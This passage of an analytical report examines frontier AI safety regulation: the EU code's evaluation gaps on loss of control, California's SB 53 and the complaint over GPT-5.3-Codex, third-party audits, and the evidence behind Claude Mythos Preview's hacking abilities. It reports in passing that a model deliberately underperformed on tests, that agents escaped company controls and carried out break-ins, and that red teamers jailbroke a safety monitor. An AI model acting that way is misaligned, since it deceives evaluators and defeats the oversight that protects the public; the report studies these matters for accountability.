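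Caban describes the result as zero coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus", but a count of 194,955 questions cannot support a claim that broad. People do test for these abilities. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, and companies have since tested whether models can do AI research. Such tests give a model a long task and tools to do it with, so a survey of benchmark questions would tend to miss them.

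The original study, *Bench-2-CoP*, reaches a more modest and better-supported conclusion about compliance, which is that public benchmarks alone cannot provide enough evidence for the risk assessment the code requires. A developer has to build its own tests for loss of control or hire someone who has them. Outsiders will find these tests harder to check than public benchmarks, so the public depends heavily on the AI Office and external evaluators in this area.

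The gap also affects the exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models. If the available benchmarks contain no questions about evading oversight, two models with identical scores can differ greatly in their ability to evade it. The code requires the benchmarks to be relevant and state of the art, so the AI Office could reject such a comparison, but only if its staff look closely at what the benchmarks contain.

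Newer benchmarks have begun to cover the subject. *Boiling the Frog* includes loss-of-control scenarios that correspond to the category in the code. It reports that attacks succeeded in 94.0% of cases and calls this "a measured deficit" against the code. Even such a high rate does not establish a breach, because the code sets no pass mark for any benchmark. A developer could reply that the scenarios don't match the tiers in its own framework, and the AI Office would then have to decide whether those tiers were reasonable.

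### Objections on cost and secrecy

Industry's main objections are that the rules cost too much and put trade secrets at risk. *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026) cites a survey commissioned by the trade association ACT | The App Association, which estimated that European and British technology start-ups each lose an average of €94,000 to €322,000 a year because regulation delays their AI launches. Even if the estimate is right, it is weak evidence against the code's testing rules, because few start-ups train models large enough for those rules to apply. The code also lets smaller companies write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help, and developers can reuse earlier assessments that still apply.

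The secrecy objection is more serious. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can represent billions of dollars of work, and each outsider with access to them adds another way they could be stolen. A company may be able to sue under a confidentiality agreement after a leak, but it cannot undo the leak. The code requires outside evaluators to have security measures and to protect trade secrets. It also allows different kinds of access, including testing over the internet or on the developer's premises, so evaluators do not need their own copy of the weights.

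In August 2026 Google DeepMind tried a technical solution with several partners, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The evaluator encrypted its test prompts, the company encrypted its model's weights, and the test ran inside a secure computing environment where neither side could see the other's material. This prevented the company from training its model on the prompts and the evaluator from stealing the model. According to Mills, the two sides released only the outputs, on terms they had approved in advance.

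The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, and its method may not work as well for larger systems. The method also seems better suited to fixed tests than to red teaming, where testers have to see how a model responds before they choose the next attack. For some evaluations, the code also calls for access to a model's internal activity. An arrangement built to hide the model would have to provide that access safely.

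### Making developers' choices visible

Access to a model does not reveal every decision behind a safety claim. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers make many value judgments that look like technical details, and that the code lets them decide which ones to disclose and how to describe them.

In the GPT-6 Astra system card, for example, OpenAI counted refusals in tests of the model's abilities as successes, assuming that the model could have done the tasks it refused. Suppose that a model fails 57 of 60 attempts and refuses the other three. Counting the refusals as failures gives a success rate of 0%, with an upper bound of 4.9%. Counting them as successes gives a rate of 5%, with an upper bound of about 12%. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one when the aim is to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but a reader who compares Astra's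 results with those of a company that counts refusals as failures could easily conclude that Astra is the more dangerous model.

The other two examples are decisions about what to accept. OpenAI released Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Anthropic gave Britain's AISI no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, then promised a few days later to host embedded outside evaluators. Martino Lena considers all these decisions defensible, but objects to relying on good faith and commercial incentives for work a regulator should do.

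Martino Lena wants the next revision of the code to have the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where such choices arise, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. Developers would have to record what they decided at each point and on what principle, but could decide as they liked. Lena thinks a first version of the taxonomy could draw on documents that companies have already published.

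This proposal is weaker than Barnett and Thiergart's because a poor answer would not let the regulator halt development. Companies could still respond with stock phrases, but their entries would be comparable, while the justifications in today's reports do not have to be. If five companies count refusals as successes and a sixth counts them as failures, the AI Office would know which one to question first, which would help a unit of only 36 people.

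## California's frontier AI law

California also requires the largest AI developers to report on their safety testing, but it leaves nearly every decision about the tests to them. In 2024 its legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have made developers test their models for severe dangers and hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

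After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their report emphasized transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests this may have encouraged Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, to try again. An earlier draft of SB 53 still required yearly independent audits, according to a summary by the bill-tracking site LegiPlex, but the version Newsom signed does not.

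### The two texts compared

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Mainly those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Developers covered | Anyone who trains such a model | Main duties only for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Testing | Assess before release whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm | Publish a framework describing how the company assesses catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise the results at release |
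| Outside evaluators | A yearly audit from 2026 | A description of how the company uses them, and of how far they took part |
| Limit on release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None |
| Largest civil penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for later violations, where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

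SB 1047 would have made developers record their tests in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". LegiPlex summarises the bill's audit rule as a duty to "annually retain a third-party auditor to perform an independent audit of compliance". The Attorney General could have asked for the auditor's unredacted report.

California's *SB 53* requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds and "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". When the company releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company that used no third-party evaluators can meet the last of these requirements by saying so.

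SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers.

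The penalties are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any developer that the main duties cover. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm could have cost about $10 million or more, because the bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train.

### What officials can check

SB 1047 would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm without specifying which tests to run, so the state could have argued in court that a company's testing was too weak. Judges would have had to decide what testing was reasonable before the field had agreed on standards, and companies would have had little idea in advance of what was enough.

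Under SB 53, officials check whether a company published a framework, whether it followed that framework, and whether its statements about catastrophic risk were true. They can do this without deciding what makes a good test, so a bad test can still be legal.

Suppose one company's framework promises 60 attempts at each dangerous task, but the company runs only 20 before launch. Another company's framework promises "appropriate testing", and the company runs five attempts. Neither company sees any successes, and the second reports its result accurately. Only the first company has broken the law, although it has much better evidence. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 14% for the first company and 45% for the second.

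Most of the eight guarantees therefore depend on what the developer chooses to promise. The developer must have thresholds but decides where to set them. Unlike the European code, the law does not address elicitation effort or margins of error. It also does not require that a second team be able to repeat the tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its report on a coding model released that February, shows how much SB 53 leaves to the company. Red teamers spent 1,375 hours attacking the monitoring system meant to block dangerous hacking requests and found six complete universal jailbreaks. Britain's AISI built another in about ten hours. OpenAI promised to fix the six jailbreaks but decided not to delay the launch because of them, since the monitor was only one of several layers of protection. That decision may have been sound, but SB 53 sets no limit on how many jailbreaks are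 acceptable and requires only an honest summary of such results.

The law usefully forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, in launch posts as well as system cards. A company could now face legal trouble if its marketing turned 60 failed attempts into "0% on dangerous tasks". However, the law exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

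### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation of a breach about five weeks after the law took effect. It accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

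The dispute concerned one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The table lists abilities that could lead to severe harm, the risks they create and the safeguards they require. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. It had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests, and OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the High level.

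For this level, an entry in the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", that is, OpenAI's own use of the model rather than its customers'. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company.

The risk column describes two dangers. Attackers could carry out far more cyberattacks, and a model could get around OpenAI's own controls. The framework says the second danger arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI's system card said the same condition was meant to apply to the safeguards. On this reading, GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need them because it lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI conceded in the card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised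 to clarify it in future versions.

OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text. The framework generally ties safeguards to the risks they are meant to reduce, and another of its tables lists a misalignment report as a possible response to long-range autonomy. But the safeguards column does not include the words "in conjunction with". It does include other conditions, such as "for external deployment", so OpenAI could have added one about autonomy. When the framework came out in April 2025, the LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that High hacking ability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. After the launch, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode disagreed with the claim of ambiguity, writing that "it doesn’t look ambiguous to me".

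The Midas Project's reading seems more natural. But even under OpenAI's reading, the company had to judge whether the model had long-range autonomy. The system card says that OpenAI lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and relied on proxy tests. OpenAI told Fortune that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

OpenAI also used different standards of proof for the two abilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it did not yet have evidence of it. The two abilities overlap, since High cybersecurity ability includes automating a whole cyberattack against reasonably well-defended targets, and the framework gives a cyberattack without human direction as an example of long-range autonomy. It is hard to see why OpenAI would be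 confident that the model lacked the second ability when it couldn't rule out the first.

The other evidence in the card is mixed. The security firm Irregular tested whether GPT-5.3-Codex could plan and carry out multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of the challenges. This supports OpenAI's position. But CAISI, the American government's testing body, saw the model continue to make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that the results of its simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Apollo Research found that the model rarely acted deceptively but sometimes underperformed on purpose in tests of its knowledge, which is a reason to be careful about conclusions drawn from its failures.

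OpenAI probably didn't have the safeguards, whether or not they were required. It had been monitoring its staff's use of such models, but only after the fact. The card says this monitoring could not prevent harm as an adequate safeguard would, though OpenAI thought it suggested the model had a low tendency towards misalignment.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public ruling on the complaint seems to have followed. California did sue OpenAI in November 2026, but over its agents' break-ins that summer. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. These incidents came months later and can't establish that GPT-5.3-Codex was unsafe, but they suggest that the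 disputed clause addressed a real problem, because models had escaped the company's controls during its own tests.

### Does the law reward promising less?

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that SB 53 requires little more of companies than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it. Under such a law, each precise promise gives officials something to enforce, so a company's lawyers have reason to prefer vague ones. OpenAI faced a complaint because its framework specified a level of ability and the safeguards required at that level. A company that had promised only to "consider appropriate measures" could have released the same model with much less legal risk.

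The rewording that OpenAI announced points in that direction. A clause that required misalignment safeguards only for models with both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy would be clearer than the old one, but it would apply to fewer models and depend on an ability that OpenAI said it could not yet measure well. So a company can reduce its legal risk by making a narrow promise as well as by making a vague one. This one case isn't enough to show that companies in general have weakened their frameworks because of SB 53.

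Under the law, a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could still lower its standards, but it would have to do so publicly, where employees, customers and other governments could object. This rule is less effective if a company can change what its framework means by publishing an interpretation in a system card. OpenAI published its interpretation on the day it released the model. If the old text did require the safeguards, OpenAI should have met the requirement or changed the framework before the launch.

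A court could discourage unclear promises by interpreting them against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with contracts. The legislature could also set a minimum level of detail. For example, if a safeguard depends on whether a model has some ability, the legislature could require the company to say how it will test for that ability and what it will do if the result is inconclusive. Either change would have helped with GPT-5.3-Codex without requiring the state to design the tests.

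### The case for disclosure

The best defence of SB 53 is that lawmakers did not know enough to write detailed testing rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Because companies have much of the expertise, SB 53 lets them design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence behind those practices. Officials can then check the companies' claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write better rules.

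The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives this argument some support. OpenAI had published its framework and system cards before the law required it to, so not all of the disclosure was due to SB 53. But the law turned a disagreement about a voluntary policy into a possible violation, and outsiders could compare the company's promise with its conduct. They also learned that a leading developer had no robust test for an ability on which an important safeguard depended, which would be useful to a legislator writing the next law.

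The argument is weaker on verification. SB 53 does not give California the European AI Office's power to demand access to a model and test it. The Attorney General can issue subpoenas, but CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that, according to the November lawsuit, OpenAI answered them with "a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If this one-sided account is accurate, officials could not easily establish even how many incidents there had been, which is much simpler than establishing whether a model has long-range autonomy.

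Singer, Ziosi and colleagues don't claim that disclosure is enough. They write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and that California has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They treat the level of detail in frameworks as an open question for the state. One contributor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the expert report that Newsom had asked for and now works at Anthropic. Another has joined the state agency that receives companies' incident reports. Both know the law well, but they may also be inclined to think its approach can work.

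### Outside audits and who could do them

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, but only Illinois added compulsory audits. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is mostly about published safety frameworks and incident reports. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. From January 2028, it will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

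An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal records could have examined the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint much more closely than the Midas Project could. The auditor could have asked how widely staff were using the model, what the proxy tests had found and how the company had interpreted the clause before anyone complained. But a compliance audit would not necessarily cover whether the framework was good. If a company promised five attempts and made five, the auditor could truthfully report that it had complied.

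*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the founding framework of AVERI, calls for more than that. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, leads AVERI. Under the framework, auditors with secure access to confidential information would verify developers' safety claims and judge their systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checks that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. It also finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in more established industries. AVERI supported the Illinois bill, so it presumably thinks the profession can improve by 2028.

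California is trying to build up the AI auditing profession before deciding how much to require of it. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets out how independent organisations can verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported. The state has until January 2028 to certify the verifiers, the same month the Illinois audits become compulsory. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November whether the most powerful developers should have evaluators embedded in their companies, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. *Regulatory Policies on Ethics Evaluations for Large-Scale AI Systems* (Gupta, 2025) criticises the audits under New York City's hiring law for poor statistical rigour, and a law that made audits compulsory before defining an adequate one could have the same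 problem.

Independent testing of AI models has plenty of political support. The news organisation CalMatters reported in *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) that nearly 30 countries had backed a call for independent evaluations, and that about three in four Californians thought the government should require testing of advanced models. More than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed a letter supporting standards for their own work.

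The evaluators' independence is more doubtful, because they usually sign contracts with the companies whose models they test. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state assemblymember behind the registry, told CalMatters that evaluators had admitted to being careful because "we want them to let us back in". The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI when it investigated the company's agents after the summer's attack on Hugging Face. The credits paid for the use of a model from the same family as the one that had taken part in the attack. A company that didn't want an investigation could have refused to provide them, although this doesn't mean that METR went easy on OpenAI. A registry can make such arrangements public, but evaluators would still need another source of money and a legal right of access before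 they could criticize the companies they test without risking their work.

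## Claude Mythos Preview: hacking tests as launch news

California's law requires a public report when a large developer releases a model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the general public. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and at writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. Anthropic therefore offered it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model to help participants find and fix flaws in important software.

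Anthropic said in a footnote to the system card that its safety framework did not require it to hold the model back. It therefore didn't base the decision to do so on a threshold fixed in advance, and outsiders had to judge that decision from the evidence.

### The evidence at launch

Most of that evidence is in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical post by Anthropic staff for security researchers. The post compares the model with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then.

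| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproducing 1,507 known flaws from a description (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |
| Writing exploits from known crashes in the Firefox browser | 2 successes in several hundred attempts | 181 successes |
| One attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source software | No complete takeovers | 10 complete takeovers |

The model also solved every challenge Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, so the company no longer considers Cybench informative.

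The Firefox result is the most dramatic and needs the most explanation. According to the system card, testers gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, and let it try five times with each group. If the 181 successes came from these 250 trials, the success rate was 72%. But almost every success used the same two flaws, whichever crashes the model started from. Mythos Preview could exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, unreliably. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain an attack that gets past the first defences.

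Critics could lose these details too. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in an essay written with David Lie, accused Anthropic of showing the public only a "highlight reel". But Schneier (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, also wrote that the model had turned flaws "it found" in Firefox into 181 "usable attacks". The older model had found the flaws, and the attacks would not have worked on a complete browser without a way past the sandbox. (Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview did get past a browser's sandbox in a separate case.)

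The tests on real software are harder to dismiss because the flaws were previously unknown, so the model could not have learned them in training. Carlini and colleagues describe a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search that found it took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system, and wrote an exploit that gives an attacker complete control of certain servers.

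Other results were more modest. The model found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that every automated test had missed, but Carlini and colleagues did not consider it critical and thought it would be hard to exploit. The announcement made the flaw one of its three showcase examples without mentioning this assessment. The model also found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them. Its only successful attacks on Linux required the attacker to already have an ordinary account on the machine.

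Comparisons with people were less rigorous. The announcement claims that AI models can now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws. In support, the technical post reports that professional testers thought some exploits the model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. It also reports that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. These anecdotes are striking, but they don't come from a trial in which experts and the model attempted the same tasks.

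### Thousands of severe flaws

The most widely spread claim was that the model had found thousands of severe flaws. In the technical post, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they could not be certain the flaws were severe. Hired security experts had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89%. If that rate held for the remaining reports, the model had found more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones.

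The announcement omits the condition and says that the model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, with "some in every major operating system and web browser". It mentions neither the 198 reviews nor the extrapolation. A looser sentence further down says that the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws "in every major operating system and every major web browser", along with other software. A hurried reader could easily conclude that each system had thousands.

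Fortune (2026) repeated the first version and kept the words "According to Anthropic". The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026) stated the second version as fact and left out "other software". *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported without attribution that the model had found and exploited flaws in every major operating system and browser. By then a reader could not tell that the evidence came from the model's developer, or that outsiders couldn't check most of it because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched.

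Tom's Hardware supplied the missing qualification in the headline of *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*, objecting that the claim relied on "just 198 manual reviews". This is a fair complaint about the announcement, but 198 is not a small sample for estimating the agreement rate. If Anthropic had picked the reports at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 84% to 93%. But Anthropic sent its reviewers the most severe findings first, so the sample may not represent the rest.

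### What later reviews confirmed

Anthropic did give outsiders a way to check some of its claims later, by publishing digital fingerprints of reports it could not yet release. Once a flaw is fixed, or at most 135 days after Anthropic reported it to the software's maintainers, the company is supposed to publish the report, and anyone can confirm that it matches the fingerprint. A fingerprint doesn't show that the report is correct, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, but it means Anthropic can't rewrite the report unnoticed.

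In May the company published a follow-up, *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). By then the model had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws and 62.4% to be real and severe. Applying the second rate to all 6,202 gives nearly 3,900 severe flaws. Glasswing's partners reported more than ten thousand others in their own software. So "thousands" was probably right. The severity ratings look less reliable than they did in April, since only 69% of the real flaws kept a high or critical rating after review.

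Software maintainers were even more critical of Claude's severity ratings. About five months after the launch, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, checked Anthropic's public ledger for *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Among the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that severe. Maintainers may be inclined to play down flaws in their own code, but they also know best whether an attacker could reach that code. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while its ledger listed only 202.

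Far fewer flaws have been fixed than found. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November, including some found by other Claude models. It had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had patched 629 that Anthropic knew of. Anthropic attributes the gap to a shortage of people to check and fix flaws, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Users are safer only once they have installed a fix, so the number of patched flaws matters most to customers.

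### The British government's test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model in April and published its own account, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve a year earlier. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

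With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the completion rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The model's performance was still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit, so an attacker with more computing might do better. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

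The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial system. In May AISI tested a newer version, which completed the company network simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

AISI's test added an independent tester, a comparison with other companies' models and a plain statement of what the result could not show. It gave some support to Anthropic's warning about attacks but did not test the claim about thousands of flaws.

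### Epoch AI's review

By June people were arguing about whether the model was exceptional. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several hacking tests and had launched without causing a disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities.

To measure how well models exploit flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and plotted models' scores by date. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), which would have put a model this good around November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

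Epoch AI also found two reasons why the models had looked so similar. Several of the tests were too easy, so both models scored near the maximum. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Glasswing's partners received. When a report omits the exact version of a model, people can disagree about the model because they are correctly describing different versions.

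The index depends partly on the companies. Epoch AI took many scores from developers' own reports, and much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four sets of tests: one by Anthropic, two whose development Anthropic had supported, and one by AISI. Still, the model is ahead of the trend even at the low end of the interval, and AISI's results also suggest this.

The evidence on the model's ability to find flaws was less clear, because no benchmark of this ability was still hard enough for the best models. Epoch AI looked instead at publicly recorded flaws in the software of 21 notable organisations. The number of high- and critical-severity flaws was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given companies up to $100 million worth of free use of the model to look for flaws. An older model might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid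 for as much searching.

Epoch AI cites two pieces of evidence that older models were already good at this. The security company AISLE reported that even some small public models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview reported five flaws, but only one was real, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier AI tools, but those tools had already searched curl, so there may have been little left to find.

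Settling the question would require giving an old and a new model the same code and budget. Anthropic's test on 7,000 entry points comes close, though it mixes finding flaws with exploiting them. In that test, Mythos Preview caused 595 of the milder crashes, roughly two to four times as many as Opus 4.6, depending on whether Anthropic's categories overlap. In the Firefox exploit test, it had about 90 times as many successes. These figures fit Epoch AI's view that the big jump was in exploiting flaws. Epoch AI thinks the practical advantage in finding them lies more in fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter.

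Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (May 2026) that the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks had concerned them most. Yet the most quoted sentence of the launch was about how many flaws the model had found. That number is more impressive to a general reader, but it is a weaker reason for keeping the model from the public.

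### A warning that also advertises

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also telling customers how powerful the product is. On launch day, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) listed the model for cloud customers and presented its "state-of-the-art capabilities" in cybersecurity as a benefit. Anthropic had already set prices of $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens, to apply once the free credits ran out. By October it had made restricted access a permanent programme with three tiers. Some of the partners who praised the model, such as Palo Alto Networks, sell security products and also benefit when customers worry about attacks.

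Restricting the model also made the advertisement hard to check. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who thought it "smells overhyped" because outsiders could not evaluate the powerful model Anthropic was praising. Schneier called the restriction "evidence of seriousness" in April, but was more critical by June. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move", accused the press of having "uncritically parroted" Anthropic's claims, and said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. That last claim goes further than the evidence because, as one reader pointed out in the comments, Anthropic had not released the data needed to show it.

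The suspicion about motives is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the warning was true. AISI and Epoch AI largely confirmed the part about attacks. Anthropic also gave up sales of its best model for two months. It released the model's successors in June, and days later the US government briefly forced the company to withdraw them. A pure advertisement would also not have included the failures on Linux. The software developer Simon Willison, who had no part in Glasswing's launch, wrote that day that the restriction "sounds necessary to me" (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Rob Wiblin, a podcast host accused of being too alarmist about the model, later put the chance that its abilities had been overstated at "50/50" (Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

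Anthropic could hardly have stayed silent anyway, since it had accidentally leaked the model's existence two weeks before the launch, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. If it had then said nothing, maintainers would have received a flood of reports without knowing why, and companies would have had less reason to speed up their security updates before other developers built similar models. The Next Web reported that the chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary called the heads of banks about the model. They could not have done so if Anthropic had kept it secret. The public would also have had no chance to object to a private company choosing whose software got defended first. Schneier and Lie objected, arguing that fifty large organisations could not substitute for specialists in medical devices or industrial controls.

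So the case for a public warning is strong, but it doesn't excuse the wording. Anthropic could have added "based on expert review of 198 reports" to its announcement without helping attackers. It could also have published the false-alarm rate, which Schneier and Lie asked for in April. The review figures it released in May partly meet that request, but they cover only findings that the model had rated as severe.

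### GPT-2 in 2019

One reader of Schneier's April essay dismissed the danger claim as "pure marketing hype", like OpenAI's claim about GPT-2. OpenAI announced the language model in February 2019 but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and phishing messages. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then, two young researchers had built and published their own copy. OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

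The fears about GPT-2, which people often call a false alarm, were more accurate about later models than about GPT-2 itself. GPT-2 did little visible harm, and its writing soon wandered off the subject, so the immediate danger was probably small. Within a few years, though, more capable models were writing spam, phishing messages and fake news sites on a large scale. Delaying the release also gave researchers some time to study how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it, though the delay could not have lasted long once others knew how to build the model.

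Anthropic likewise expected other developers to catch up soon, and its restriction could only buy time. But it had much better evidence of immediate danger than OpenAI did in 2019. Anthropic had working exploits for software already in use, while OpenAI had samples of fluent text and a list of possible uses. Within weeks, a government institute had also watched Anthropic's model take over a simulated company network.

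## The US government's own model tests

When the US government tests AI models, it is often also the main reader of the results. Its testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. In 2025 CAISI published a comparison of Chinese and American models. By the following summer, other parts of the government were influencing when American companies could release models, under rules that officials refused to publish.

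### The DeepSeek evaluation

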